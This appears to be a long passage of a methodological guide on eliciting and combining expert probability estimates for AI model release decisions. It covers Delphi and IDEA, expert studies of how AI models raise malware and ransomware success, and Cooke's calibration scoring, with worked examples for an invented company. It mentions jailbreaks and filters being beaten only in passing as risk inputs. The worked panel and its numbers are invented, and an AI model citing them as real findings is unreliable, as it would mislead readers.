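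Catastrophic harm, the most serious level, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as the global collapse of democracy. Without new protections, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing it. The average estimate was 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%) and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. With pragmatic efforts, both averages fell to about 12%.

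These averages don't show how far anyone moved between rounds. The forms came pre-filled with each expert's previous answers, which saved time but made it easiest to leave them unchanged. Of the 272 experts, 58 did not complete all three rounds, so not everyone had the same chance to reconsider.

The experts also rated how vulnerable various groups were to each risk, on a scale from 1 to 5. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and a majority were on the median itself. They give the required majority as 60% in one place and 50% in another. Ratings with a median of 5 reached consensus 81% of the time, compared with 14% for ratings with a median of 3. Part of this difference comes from the rule itself. A median of 5 means that at least half the panel chose the top score, which nearly meets the majority requirement,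 while a median of 3 doesn't require half the panel to have chosen 3.

The study's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, argues that most risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable. That could be a good reason to regulate the industry, but it doesn't help a company decide whether to release one model. The ratings cover everything anyone might do with AI by 2030, and most of that risk would remain if the company held its model back. The study didn't ask the experts which protections work, and each could imagine a different set of "pragmatic" efforts, so we can't tell from a fall from 21% to 12% how well a particular filter works.

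The harm scale also fits safeguard decisions badly. It splits OpenAI's definition of severe harm across two levels, with thousands of deaths in the fourth and hundreds of billions of dollars in losses in the fifth. A loss of $50 billion falls in neither, because the fourth stops at $10 billion and the fifth starts at $100 billion.

The percentages may also be unreliable. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that risk specialists may be less well calibrated than forecasters, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. Of the 826 people they invited directly or through colleagues, 163 took part. Other participants nominated themselves or came through professional networks.

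### How IDEA differs

IDEA stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate. It is a modified form of Delphi in which the reviewers talk to each other but never have to agree.

1. *Investigate.* Each reviewer studies the evidence and privately gives a first estimate with reasons, often using the four-step question. The facilitator then shows everyone the estimates without names.
2. *Discuss.* The reviewers meet, usually online. The facilitator asks what could make the highest and lowest answers right, checks that everyone has read the question the same way, and asks for evidence that others lack.
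3. *Estimate.* Each reviewer privately gives a second estimate, which can be the same as the first.
4. *Aggregate.* The facilitator combines the second estimates by a formula that the organisers chose beforehand.

A conversation can quickly clear up a misunderstanding that might persist through two rounds of written comments. But it gives up some of the protection that Delphi's anonymity provides, because anyone who defends an estimate aloud reveals that it is theirs, even if the first estimates were anonymous.

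Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) adapt IDEA for AI risks in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They give specialists basic forecasting advice and simple calibration exercises, and have superforecasters, who are used to testing probabilities, question the specialists' reasons during the discussion. A single risk model can take each specialist up to a month of part-time work.

### Whether second estimates are more accurate

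The Great Barrier Reef study is one of the more direct tests of IDEA. Participants in eight groups answered 14 questions about future conditions on the reef. Discussion and a second round improved both individual and group judgments. But people may also improve just from thinking about a question twice. Separating the two effects requires a comparison group that answers again without discussion, like the one Rowe and Wright used.

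A much larger experiment supports discussion in small groups. In *Aggregated Knowledge from a Small Number of Debates Outperforms the Wisdom of Large Crowds* (2018), Joaquin Navajas and colleagues asked 5,180 people general-knowledge questions such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People answered alone, discussed some of the questions in groups of five, and then answered alone again. The average of four groups' agreed answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of separate first answers. The groups had to agree, which IDEA avoids, and answering general-knowledge questions is very different from forecasting attacks. Still, the result suggests that a facilitator with ten reviewers should consider two separate discussions of five.

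IDEA groups have also predicted which scientific findings would hold up when others repeated the studies. *Predicting and Reasoning about Replicability Using Structured Groups* (2023) reports that 25 participants in five groups correctly classified 84% of 25 findings. The groups did well on questions with known answers, but the figure alone doesn't show how much the discussion contributed.

The case for second estimates is therefore reasonable but modest. It is strongest when reviewers have misread the question or hold different evidence, since discussion can correct misreadings and let reviewers share what they know. When everyone has the same evidence and nobody can check the answer, as is often true of AI risk panels, closer agreement is weak evidence of greater accuracy.

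### Two groups estimate the chance of malware

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, used IDEA to turn an AI model's test results into a probability of harm. In their scenario, a crime group has already tricked its way into a large company's systems and now needs working malware. Forecasters in a separate study had put the group's chance of success without AI at 25%. Murray and colleagues asked experts how much an AI model would raise that chance.

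The researchers described the model's ability using Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. They chose five puzzles that had taken between 7 minutes and 5.5 hours. For each puzzle, the experts assumed it was the hardest one the model could solve and estimated the crime group's chance of success.

Of the 20 specialists invited, 11 accepted and nine attended the two-hour online workshop. The organisers split them into two groups, separating people from the same organisation. For each puzzle, participants had seven and a half minutes to read and make a first estimate, five to discuss it, and two and a half to make a second estimate. Two people left halfway through, and the researchers later excluded two others who had misunderstood the question.

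The published answers come from seven people, only five of whom answered for all five puzzles. They give these averages:

| Hardest puzzle the model can solve (fastest human time) | Group A, first estimate | Group A, second estimate | Group B, first estimate | Group B, second estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 30.0% | 28.3% | 41.8% | 27.0% |
| 42 minutes | 43.0% | 41.5% | 27.4% | 27.7% |
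| 2 hours 3 minutes | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 51.7% | 58.3% | 33.5% | 33.0% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70.0% | 71.7% | 37.5% | 38.0% |

The discussion may have corrected at least one serious error. For the easiest puzzle, one person in Group B first said 75%, three times the baseline, then changed to 30%. That one change accounts for most of the fall in Group B's average.

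Discussion then reduced disagreement within each group but not between the groups. The gap between a group's highest and lowest answers narrowed in nine of the ten cases, and in the tenth the two answers were already identical. The gap between the groups' averages grew from 18 to 25 percentage points for the four-hour puzzle and went from about 33 to 34 points for the hardest puzzle.

Each group had settled on its own argument. Group A thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that could solve hard puzzles would help them greatly. Group B thought that real attacks are messier than puzzles and that few criminals know how to use such a model well. Group B's reasoning also carried over from one puzzle to the next. One member wrote beside their first estimate for the last puzzle that the earlier discussion had changed what they focused on. So even the private first estimates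 were not independent from the second puzzle onward.

For the hardest puzzle, Group A's final answers ranged from 70% to 75%, while both people left in Group B said 38%. Either group alone would have seemed close to agreement. Comparing them showed how much the result depended on who had talked to whom, although with only three people in Group A and two in Group B, the split could also have arisen by chance.

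Murray and colleagues conclude that the models available at the time raised the chance of success from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve all of Cybench would raise it to 40–65%. They present their curve as an illustration of the trend and acknowledge the small sample and short discussions. Some participants felt that seeing the puzzles in order of difficulty pushed them to raise their answers each time. Others asked what defences the victim had, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the puzzle every time or only once. The organisers should have settled these points before the workshop.

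The study also left safeguards out, because experts assumed that the criminals could use all of the model's abilities. Suppose the criminals get that access with probability q and otherwise keep their 25% chance. Their overall chance of success is then

q × (chance with the model) + (1 − q) × 25%

For the hardest puzzle, Group A's figures imply 67% and Group B's imply 37% if q is 0.9, but 30% and 26% if q is 0.1. The groups' disagreement about the model's usefulness hardly matters when the safeguards are strong and q is therefore low. A panel on safeguards should therefore spend most of its time on q, which the malware panel never discussed.

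### Fifty estimates for one ransomware attack

Murray and colleagues took the same approach further in their December 2025 cyber risk models. They built nine models but asked human experts about only one, in which a moderately skilled criminal group uses ransomware against a small or medium-sized business. They contacted 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part.

The scenario had ten parts, including the number of criminal groups, the number of attacks each makes in a year, the chance of success at each step, and the damage. Experts estimated each part for AI models of five ability levels, which makes 50 estimates per person. For each estimate, they answered the four-step question and gave a reason, which came to about 200 numbers in each of the two rounds. To reduce the work, the researchers did not ask about steps that already had at least an 85% chance of success without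 AI.

The experts worked in their own time, met online to discuss their first estimates, and then revised them alone. To combine the results, the researchers repeatedly picked one expert at random and drew every part of the scenario from that person's answers. This gives each expert equal weight and avoids mixing one person's view of the attackers with another's view of the defences.

The discussion showed why the experts disagreed. Some thought AI would bring in many new attackers. Others replied that technical skill is not the main barrier, since established ransomware gangs vet newcomers and one had demanded a deposit of one bitcoin. Experts also disagreed about whether a model that excels at coding would be any better at negotiating a ransom, which someone could test. Estimates for moving through the victim's network varied widely too, partly because an attacker can do this either by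 exploiting software or by deceiving employees. AI might help a great deal with one and little with the other, so the researchers could have asked about them separately.

The experts disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, as the assumed model became more capable. Two sets of answers suggest that the task was too demanding. One expert gave a figure that was one third of the no-AI baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Another gave the same answer for all five ability levels.

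The researchers also calculated, for each expert, the correlation between the width of their ranges and how far their best guesses were from the group's average. A correlation of 1 would mean that the person's ranges widened consistently with distance from the average. The correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. Murray and colleagues think a low score may indicate overconfidence or underconfidence, but acknowledge that the whole group could be wrong. The measure would be a bad basis for weighting reviewers, because someone who alone knows about a serious flaw should be confident and far from the average, and would get a low score for it.

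Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. No data directly link a benchmark score to real attacks, so the estimates rest on opinion, and experts find it hard to judge rare but enormous losses. Like the malware study, the models also assume that attackers have full access to the AI. The researchers defend this assumption because determined attackers could still get around the safeguards of leading AI models. They suggest adding the probability of access as a separate factor once safeguards improve, but a company deciding whether its own safeguards are adequate needs to include it.

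### Choosing between Delphi and IDEA

IDEA is usually the better choice when reviewers can speak freely and the question is complicated, because they notice misunderstandings quickly. Delphi is safer when reviewers have reason to fear one another or when someone has to check what they share. The facilitator can also combine the two by starting with a written exchange and holding a meeting only for the points that remain unclear.

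A reviewer may have confidential evidence, such as an unpublished test or knowledge of a working jailbreak. If the other reviewers can't see it, they can only defer to that person or ignore them, and neither is a good way to revise an estimate. The best solution is to give every reviewer access under the same confidentiality agreement before the first round. If the company refuses, a written Delphi lets the facilitator remove dangerous or secret details from each message before passing it on. If even a summary would reveal too much, the facilitator should report the combined result with and without that reviewer's estimate.

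A junior engineer is unlikely to contradict the head of safety in a meeting, even if the first estimates were anonymous. Delphi protects the engineer better, though in a small team people may recognise each other's arguments or writing. If a meeting is necessary, the facilitator can read out the reasons on both sides so that nobody has to say which reasons are theirs. Senior people can also join a separate group.

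Reviewers who work for the developer often know the safeguards best and have the most to gain from a release. If the developer needs their estimates as well as their evidence, the facilitator can spread these reviewers across groups, as the malware study did with colleagues, so that they never form a majority.

In the invented release decision, reviewer A bases a low estimate of S on an unpublished test in which a new filter stopped almost every scripted attempt. The company lets B and C read the results under a confidentiality agreement. In the discussion that follows, the three confirm that they read the question the same way. B points out that the company's own staff wrote the test scripts, and says outside testers have beaten similar filters with their own scripts. A thinks the new filter is different. C finds both arguments partly convincing and had already allowed for them.

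All three keep their original numbers, but the facilitator now knows that A and B disagree mainly about how closely the outside testers' scripts will resemble the company's. The company could pay other testers to write a small set of new scripts and try them before the decision. If there is no time for that, the combination rule has to be applied with the disagreement unresolved.

### Signs that a discussion has gone wrong

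The most obvious warning sign is a panel that converges without anyone giving a new reason. The published answers from the malware study include reasons for the first estimates but none for the changes. One expert raised an estimate for the four-hour puzzle from 40% to 55%, and a reader can't tell whether an argument or the two higher estimates in the group caused the change. One of those higher estimates came from someone who found the puzzle very impressive "even if I personally don't understand exactly what's going on". A facilitator should ask for one sentence explaining each change, and compare the changes with who spoke most and who is senior to whom.

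Ranges that narrow without new evidence are another warning. If reviewers' 90% ranges shrank by half this way, they have probably mistaken agreement for knowledge. The facilitator should also watch which answers get challenged. Anthropic questioned only the employees whose survey answers implied higher risk, and a discussion can be similarly one-sided if reviewers ask only the pessimist for proof.

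Reviewers may also be deferring to the figures they were given. In the malware study, one first estimate was 25.1%, just 0.1 percentage points above the supplied baseline. Murray and colleagues tested for this by sending a cybersecurity expert a risk model in which they had falsified three of the twelve probabilities and the reasons for them. The expert disputed all three. One expert's response doesn't show that a whole panel would do the same, but a facilitator could run the same test in a practice session, provided everyone learns the true figures before the real questions begin.

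When these signs appear, the facilitator can't repair the second estimates by asking for a third, because the reviewers can't forget what they heard. But the first estimates are still available, and the organisers should commit in advance to reporting the combined result of each round. If the first round would block a release and the second would allow it, the decision-maker should know that the discussion made the difference, and should read the reviewers' stated reasons for changing their minds.

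## Scoring and weighting reviewers: Cooke's classical model

After their discussion, reviewers A, B and C still disagree about S, and the company needs a single probability to compare with its limit of 0.20. Roger Cooke's classical model combines their answers in a linear pool, giving more weight to reviewers who did better on the seed questions. It is called classical because Cooke scores a reviewer much as a classical statistician tests a hypothesis.

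### Agreeing on the method before the result

Some organisers convene experts to take a census of the views in a profession, and others to give every interest group an equal say. Cooke's aim is what he calls rational consensus. As Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, explain it, everyone involved accepts a method for producing the panel's answer before anyone knows what the answer will be. Nobody has to adopt the answer as a personal belief. The method must meet four conditions:

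- *Accountability.* Competent outsiders can inspect all the data and calculations and reproduce the result.
- *Empirical control.* The organisers check the experts' numbers against facts.
- *Neutrality.* The method encourages experts to state their true opinions and does not favour any result.
- *Fairness.* The organisers treat all experts equally until the scores are in.

Accountability is the hardest of these to arrange for AI safeguards. The published record of Cooke's studies includes the experts' names and answers but doesn't show who gave which answer. A company could do the same, but some of its seed questions may reveal how to get past a filter, so outside checkers would have to work under a confidentiality agreement. Reproducing results has also been difficult. In *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, Cooke (2016) complains that other researchers'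 recalculation of 28 studies bore little resemblance to the published figures, and admits that some published figures came from old software that handled very low scores badly. Hanea and Nane later reproduced the scores of 74 of 79 studies.

Anyone who rejects the result afterwards has to show that the method violated some further condition that a scientific method must meet. Hanea and Nane knew of nobody who had identified such a condition. This strict standard makes sense for a release decision, where people can easily find fault with a method once they know whom it favours. But the standard should not stop a company from acting on new facts. If someone finds a serious jailbreak after the elicitation, the panel needs to answer again.

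If the organisers can't find seed questions that everyone considers relevant to the target question, Cooke and Goossens also advise them to settle for a census or a balance of interests instead of attempting rational consensus.

### Testing a reviewer as a hypothesis

A reviewer who gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile divides the possible values into four intervals, with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. Cooke treats these probabilities as a hypothesis about all her answers and tests it by counting how many true values fall in each interval.

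The invented company uses ten seed questions, the most common number in studies of this kind, though fewer than Hanea and Nane advise. For A, one true value falls in the lowest interval, six in the next, two in the third and one in the highest. Dividing by ten gives the shares s₁ to s₄, which the facilitator compares with the stated probabilities p₁ to p₄ by calculating the relative information:

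I(s, p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and an interval with no true values contributes zero. The sum is zero if the shares match the probabilities exactly and positive otherwise. The formula uses ratios because the same difference is proportionally larger in a tail than in the middle. An extra 0.05 doubles a tail's expected share of 0.05 but increases a middle interval's expected share of 0.45 by a ninth.

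| Interval | Stated probability | A's share | Share × ln(share/probability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5th percentile | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.069 |
| 5th to 50th | 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.173 |
| 50th to 95th | 0.45 | 0.2 | −0.162 |
| Above the 95th percentile | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.069 |
| Sum | | | 0.149 |

Chance alone can easily produce a mismatch in ten answers, but much less easily in a hundred. The test statistic therefore takes the number of seed questions, N, into account:

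T = 2N × I(s, p)

For A, T is 20 × 0.149 = 2.98. If a reviewer's probabilities are right and the questions are independent, T approximately follows a chi-square distribution. The factor of 2 in T makes it fit this distribution, which has three degrees of freedom because the four shares must add up to 1, so any three determine the fourth.

The calibration score is the area under the curve to the right of T, which a spreadsheet can calculate. It is the probability that a reviewer whose stated probabilities are right would do at least this badly by chance.

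| Reviewer | Counts in the four intervals | Relative information | T | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.149 | 2.98 | 0.39 |
| B | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.751 | 15.01 | 0.0018 |
| C | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.044 | 0.89 | 0.83 |

A well-calibrated reviewer would get a mismatch at least as large as A's about 39% of the time, and one at least as large as B's about once in 550 times. Cooke uses the score to measure how well the data fit what the reviewer said, not to declare hypotheses true or false. The score is not the probability that a reviewer is well calibrated.

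The score also detects errors that a hit rate would miss. If all ten true values fell between a reviewer's median and 95th percentile, her 90% ranges would contain all ten, but her calibration score would be about 0.001 because her medians were all too low.

However, the score does not depend on where in an interval the true value lies. Hanea and Nane describe two imaginary experts who gave the same ranges for ten questions and differed only in four medians. One expert got all four medians exactly right, but the counting rule places a value equal to the median in the interval below it, so this expert had the same counts as A and scored 0.39. The other expert's medians were further from the truth, but this expert had the same counts as C and scored 0.83.

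The test also assumes that the seed questions are independent. In a Dutch study of dike failures, the organisers had 47 true values, but several were repeated measurements of the same quantity, so they calculated the scores as if there were only ten. An AI company could have the same problem if it took ten seed questions from tests of one filter. If the filter did unexpectedly badly, all ten answers could fall above a reviewer's medians for the same reason.

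### Measuring informativeness

Cooke's second score measures informativeness by comparing the reviewer's distribution with a flat one over the whole plausible range. If d₁ to d₄ are the lengths of the four intervals as shares of that range, the information score for one question is

0.05 ln(0.05/d₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/d₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/d₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/d₄)

This is relative information again, with the reviewer's probabilities replacing the shares and the flat distribution replacing the stated probabilities. It doesn't depend on the true value.

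The plausible range for S is 0 to 100. A's percentile values of 1, 4 and 10 divide it into intervals covering 0.01, 0.03, 0.06 and 0.90 of the range, which gives A an information score of 2.06. C's values of 2, 8 and 25 give a score of 1.26, and B's values of 10, 30 and 60 give 0.41.

For a quantity without natural limits, such as hours, the facilitator takes the smallest interval that contains every reviewer's percentiles and, on seed questions, the true value, then usually extends it by 10% of its length at each end. A reviewer's information score therefore depends partly on the other reviewers' answers, and scores from different panels aren't comparable.

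Relative information has no units, so the facilitator can sensibly average it over seed questions with different units. A standard deviation or range width would be simpler, but its size would change when someone switched from hours to minutes. Relative information also does not depend heavily on the extreme tails, which a reviewer's three percentiles barely describe.

It does not measure the width of the 90% range, though. In an example from Hanea and Nane, 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of 40, 50 and 60 score 1.14, while percentiles of 15, 17 and 75 score 1.15, although the second range is three times as wide. In the second set, 45% of the probability lies between 15 and 17, which offsets the wide upper part of the range.

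Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, gives a rule of thumb that doubling the information score corresponds roughly to halving the 90% range. This is right only for scores near 0.6, because halving both middle intervals always adds about 0.6 to the score. A score of 2, for example, rises only to about 2.6.

A reviewer's overall information score is the average over the seed questions. We assume scores of 1.2 for A, 1.1 for B and 0.9 for C.

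### From scores to weights

Each reviewer's combined score is

calibration score × information score, if the calibration score is at least the cutoff

0, if it is below the cutoff

Dividing each combined score by the sum of all of them gives weights that add up to 1.

Because the two scores are multiplied, calibration affects a reviewer's weight much more than information does. Cooke reports that information scores within a panel typically differ by a factor of less than three, while calibration scores differ by several powers of ten. In the example, B is about 20% more informative than C, but B's calibration score is about 460 times lower. A reviewer therefore can't make up for bad calibration by giving narrow ranges. Between two well-calibrated reviewers, the more informative one gets more weight.

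The cutoff is meant to keep reviewers honest. Cooke proved that with a cutoff above zero, the combined score is a proper scoring rule in the long run. As the number of seed questions grows, a reviewer who misstates her percentiles becomes almost certain to fall below the cutoff, while an honest one keeps a positive expected score. She can't make up for this by giving narrower ranges, as long as information scores are bounded.

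With ten questions, the guarantee holds only approximately. Suppose a reviewer whose beliefs follow a bell curve deliberately gives 85% ranges and calls them 90% ranges. Her expected calibration score falls by about 7%, but her information score rises by about 0.12, say from 1.2 to 1.32. Her expected combined score then rises by about 2%, so she has a small incentive to overstate her confidence.

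Cooke scores an expert's whole set of answers together instead of basing weights on the Brier score, which is proper for each individual question. He argues that a rule can encourage honesty without identifying good judges, a distinction that Nane and Cooke (2024) also emphasise in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*. In his example, someone says that each of 100 coin tosses has a 50% chance of landing heads. Her total Brier score is the same whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times, although the second result shows that her probabilities were wrong.

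### The panel's probability that S exceeds 20

The organisers of the invented panel chose a cutoff of 0.05 before anyone answered. B's calibration score of 0.0018 is below it.

| Reviewer | Calibration | Information | Combined score | Weight | Probability that S exceeds 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.39 | 1.2 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.044 |
| B | 0.0018 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.725 |
| C | 0.83 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.182 |

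The linear pool gives

0.39 × 0.044 + 0 × 0.725 + 0.61 × 0.182 = 0.13

This is below the company's limit of 0.20. Without the cutoff, B would have a weight of about 0.2%, and the pooled probability would still round to 0.13.

B's calibration score matters much more. A and C both put the probability below 0.20, so any weighted average of their estimates is too. The panel's result can exceed the limit only if B gets more than about 12% of the weight. If two of B's six misses, one from each side, had fallen inside the 90% ranges, B's calibration score would have been 0.10 and the pooled probability 0.18. With a third miss inside, B's score would have been 0.31 and the pooled probability 0.26, which would have blocked the release.

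B's low score is unlikely to be due to chance. If B's 90% ranges were accurate, B would miss six or more of ten questions about once in 7,000 times. But three of the missed values were below B's ranges and three were above, so the misses show that B's ranges are too narrow, not that B's estimates are too high. Widening B's range for S would correct this fault, but B's median would still be 30 and B would still think that S probably exceeds 20. Cooke's model instead leaves each reviewer's distribution unchanged and adjusts only its weight, so B's median loses its influence because B's ranges are too narrow.

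### Separate weights for each question

The example uses global weights, so each reviewer's weight is the same for every question. The facilitator can instead use item weights, multiplying each reviewer's calibration score by their information score for the specific question. A reviewer who knows little about one question can then give a wide range and have less influence on it.

For S, the information scores are 2.06 for A and 1.26 for C, which give item weights of 0.44 for A and 0.56 for C and a pooled probability of 0.12. A gains influence by being more certain about S, although no one can yet check whether that certainty is justified. A reviewer who wants the release could exploit this by answering the seed questions honestly and then narrowing the range for the target question. Global weights prevent this because they come entirely from the seed questions. Cooke and Goossens report that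 analysts normally use global weights unless item weights do markedly better. They also mention anecdotal evidence that item weights improve as experts get more training in giving probabilities.

### Choosing the cutoff

The theory requires a cutoff but does not determine its value. According to Cooke, analysts sometimes use a fixed threshold of 0.05 or 0.01, and sometimes set it so low that everyone receives some weight. Most often, they score the pool on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and choose the cutoff that gives it the best score.

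To optimise the cutoff, the analyst first sets it at the lowest calibration score among the reviewers, so that the pool includes everyone. The analyst calculates the pool's percentiles for each seed question, counts how many true values fall in each interval, and multiplies the pool's calibration and information scores to get a combined score. The analyst then drops the reviewer with the lowest calibration score, recalculates the weights and scores the new pool. This continues until only the best-calibrated reviewer remains, or several if they are tied. The analyst uses the pool with the highest combined score.

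The invented case has three possible pools. The probability that S exceeds 20 is 0.13 with all three reviewers or with only A and C, and 0.18 with C alone. Optimisation would therefore not change the decision but would bring the result much closer to the limit.

An analyst could also use a computer to find the weights that give the pool the best score. Cooke and Goossens reject this because the resulting weights often don't reflect how well each expert did. A poorly calibrated expert could get more weight than a good one, and experts could try to gain influence by distorting their answers.

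Even with the cutoff method, a few people often get nearly all the weight. In 15 of the 45 studies that Cooke and Goossens reviewed, a single expert got all the weight. In *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, nine clinicians answered 14 seed questions about patients with broken hips. Two surgical residents, with calibration scores of 0.53 and 0.32, got 93% of the weight between them.

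The optimised choice of experts can also change when the organisers remove one seed question. In a study of Dutch office rents with 16 seed questions, one portfolio manager received all the weight. For eight of the questions, removing just that question changed the pooled distributions about as much as the experts differed from one another. Without one of these eight, the second manager's calibration score fell below the third's, so the procedure could drop the second and keep the third, whose answers combined better with the first manager's.

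Optimisation also does not always find the best weighting. Hanea and Nane describe a defence study with 13 seed questions in which three experts tied for the highest possible calibration score, 0.928. Because they tied, the procedure had to keep or drop all three together, and their combination scored worse than the best of them did alone. Leaving out one particular expert restored the score. Hanea and Nane suspect that correlations between the experts' answers were the cause, but say nobody yet understands when this happens.

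A fixed cutoff is easier to defend for a single release decision, because the organisers can choose it without seeing any answers. But it can exclude many people. In studies before 2006, 73% of 322 experts had calibration scores below 0.05. The organisers should also decide beforehand what to do if nobody passes. Cooke's original remedy was to calculate the scores as if there had been fewer seed questions, which makes poor scores less extreme and spreads the weight more evenly. Hanea and Nane now think equal weights are much better when nobody passes.

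### What ten seed questions can distinguish

The chi-square curve is accurate only when there are many seed questions. Statisticians prefer an expected count of at least five observations in every interval, though Cooke notes that they often accept one. With ten questions, a well-calibrated reviewer's expected count in each tail is only 0.5. The expected count reaches one with 20 questions and five with 100. In simulations by Hanea and Nane, the true distribution of T was quite far from the chi-square curve with ten questions but very close to it with 100.

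For a small panel, the facilitator can calculate the scores exactly instead of using the chi-square approximation. Ten true values can fall into four intervals in 286 ways, and a computer can add up the probabilities of all those that fit at least as badly as the reviewer's result. This gives 0.38 for A, 0.0015 for B and 1 for C. C's score changes most, from 0.83 under the approximation. A perfect match would need half a true value in each tail, which is impossible, and C's counts are the closest that ten questions allow. Every other result fits worse, so C's sum includes all 286 ways and equals 1. With the exact scores, the pooled probability would be 0.14 instead of 0.13.

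A more serious problem is that the difference between A's and C's scores may not reflect a real difference in calibration. Hanea and Nane use the same two scores, 0.39 and 0.83, to show that both experts are well calibrated and that the gap is no evidence that one is much better. A would have had C's counts if two true values had fallen just above A's medians instead of just below. But the formula treats C's calibration as twice as good as A's. If the facilitator treated A and C as equally calibrated and weighted them only by informativeness, A would get 57% of the weight and the pooled probability would be 0.10.

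Ten questions can therefore separate B from the other two but can't rank A and C. Cooke describes ten questions as a compromise that reveals only large differences but doesn't exhaust the experts, and he argues that large differences are common in real panels.

Calibration scores also depend on the number of questions. If A answered 20 questions and the true values fell in the same proportions, A's score would drop from 0.39 to 0.11. With 30 questions it would be 0.03, below the cutoff of 0.05. Even C's score would fall to 0.03 with 100 questions. This is reasonable because more data make the same mismatch harder to explain by chance, but it makes the same cutoff stricter in a longer exercise. To compare reviewers who answered different numbers of questions, analysts keep each person's shares and use the smaller number for N in the formula for T.

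In *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment*, Rongen, Nane and colleagues (2025) compared the chi-square score with four alternatives, using 6,864 estimates from 49 studies. One, which Nane and Cooke proposed in 2024, has an exact distribution, so it needs no large-sample approximation, but it missed important biases. Two others were relatively insensitive to errors in the tails, where overconfidence usually shows up. The fourth, the Anderson-Darling test, gives the tails extra weight and behaved much like the chi-square score.

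All four alternatives take account of where the true value lies within an interval, so the analyst has to assume how the reviewer spreads probability between the stated percentiles. Rongen and colleagues tested two common assumptions by deleting two of the five percentiles that some experts had given and trying to predict them from the other three. Neither assumption predicted them well. Cooke's counts discard some information, but they don't depend on such an assumption.

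### Yes-or-no events

The four intervals apply only to quantities. If the company wanted the probability that someone will publish a universal jailbreak within 60 days, it would need a different version of the model. *Calibrating experts' probabilistic assessments for improved probabilistic predictions* (Hanea and Nane, 2019) describes this version. The reviewer assigns each event to one of ten probability bins, from 0–10% to 90–100%. For each bin, the analyst uses relative information to compare the share of events that happened with the bin's midpoint, then adds up the results. The sum again approximately follows a chi-square distribution, this time with ten degrees of freedom.

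This version requires far more seed questions. By one rule of thumb, an analyst should expect at least four events that happen and four that don't in every bin. The lowest bin, with a midpoint of 5%, therefore needs 80 questions, and all ten bins together need 288. Hanea and Nane knew of only a couple of real applications of this version.

One proposed score needs no large-sample approximation. It compares the total number of events that happened with the total implied by the reviewer's probabilities, but errors can cancel out in a total. Suppose a reviewer puts ten events in the 5% bin and ten in the 95% bin, and all of the first ten happen but none of the others do. Her probabilities imply a total of ten, and ten events happened, so she gets a perfect score of 1 even though she was wrong about every event.

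In their 2021 chapter, Hanea and Nane also advise against mixing quantities and yes-or-no events in one exercise. The invented company avoids this mix because S is a percentage, and reviewers can give percentiles for it as they do for the seed questions.

### The influence of a reviewer with zero weight

Reviewers with zero weight still help determine the plausible range for quantities without natural limits. Suppose the facilitator had ignored S's upper limit of 100 and used the usual 10% extension. Removing B from the panel would then lower the top of the range from about 66 to about 27, because the highest remaining percentile would be C's 25. A's top 5% of probability would cover a much shorter interval, so A's probability that S exceeds 20 would fall from 0.04 to 0.02. B's answers to seed questions can also change the ranges for those questions, and therefore A's and C's information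 scores and weights.

This can affect the pool noticeably. In an ice-sheet study that Hanea and Nane describe, only two experts had weight after optimisation. Removing either hardly changed the pool's calibration score, but removing a third, who had zero weight, reduced it from 0.7 to 0.3. By Hanea and Nane's own standard, a difference of that size between two acceptable scores should be of little concern, but it shows that removing an expert is not the same as giving that expert zero weight.

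The analyst also keeps on file the reasons of experts given zero weight, and can test how the result would change if another expert dropped out. If the panel exchanged reasons, a zero-weight expert may already have changed other experts' estimates.

Cooke and Goossens suggest telling a worried client that zero weight doesn't mean zero value, because other experts have already contributed what the unweighted expert knows. This is often true under optimisation, which can drop well-calibrated experts whose answers add little, but it isn't true of B. Neither A nor C gives a median near 30, and B has zero weight because of the seed questions, not because someone else made the same point. B expects a high S because outside testers have beaten similar filters with their own scripts. A low calibration score is no evidence against that, so the facilitator should report this reason to the company alongside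 the pooled probability of 0.13.

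## Choosing a combination rule: the evidence on performance weights

With Cooke's performance weights, the invented panel's probability that S exceeds 20 was 0.13, below the company's limit of 0.20, so the company could release the model. Most of the common alternative rules would have blocked the release.

### Five rules, two decisions

With equal weights, the linear pool is the average of the reviewers' three probabilities, (0.044 + 0.725 + 0.182)/3 = 0.32. B's estimate contributes 0.24 of the 0.32.

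A facilitator can also average percentiles instead of probabilities. Each combined percentile (the 5th, 50th and 95th) is then the mean of the three answers for that percentile. The facilitator could also take the median of those answers instead of the mean. To take the geometric mean of the three distributions, the facilitator multiplies their heights at every value of S, takes the cube root, and rescales the result so that the total probability is 1.

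| Rule | 50th percentile | 95th percentile | Probability that S exceeds 20 | Release allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance weights | 6.5 | 25 | 0.13 | Yes |
| Median of the percentiles | 8 | 25 | 0.18 | Yes |
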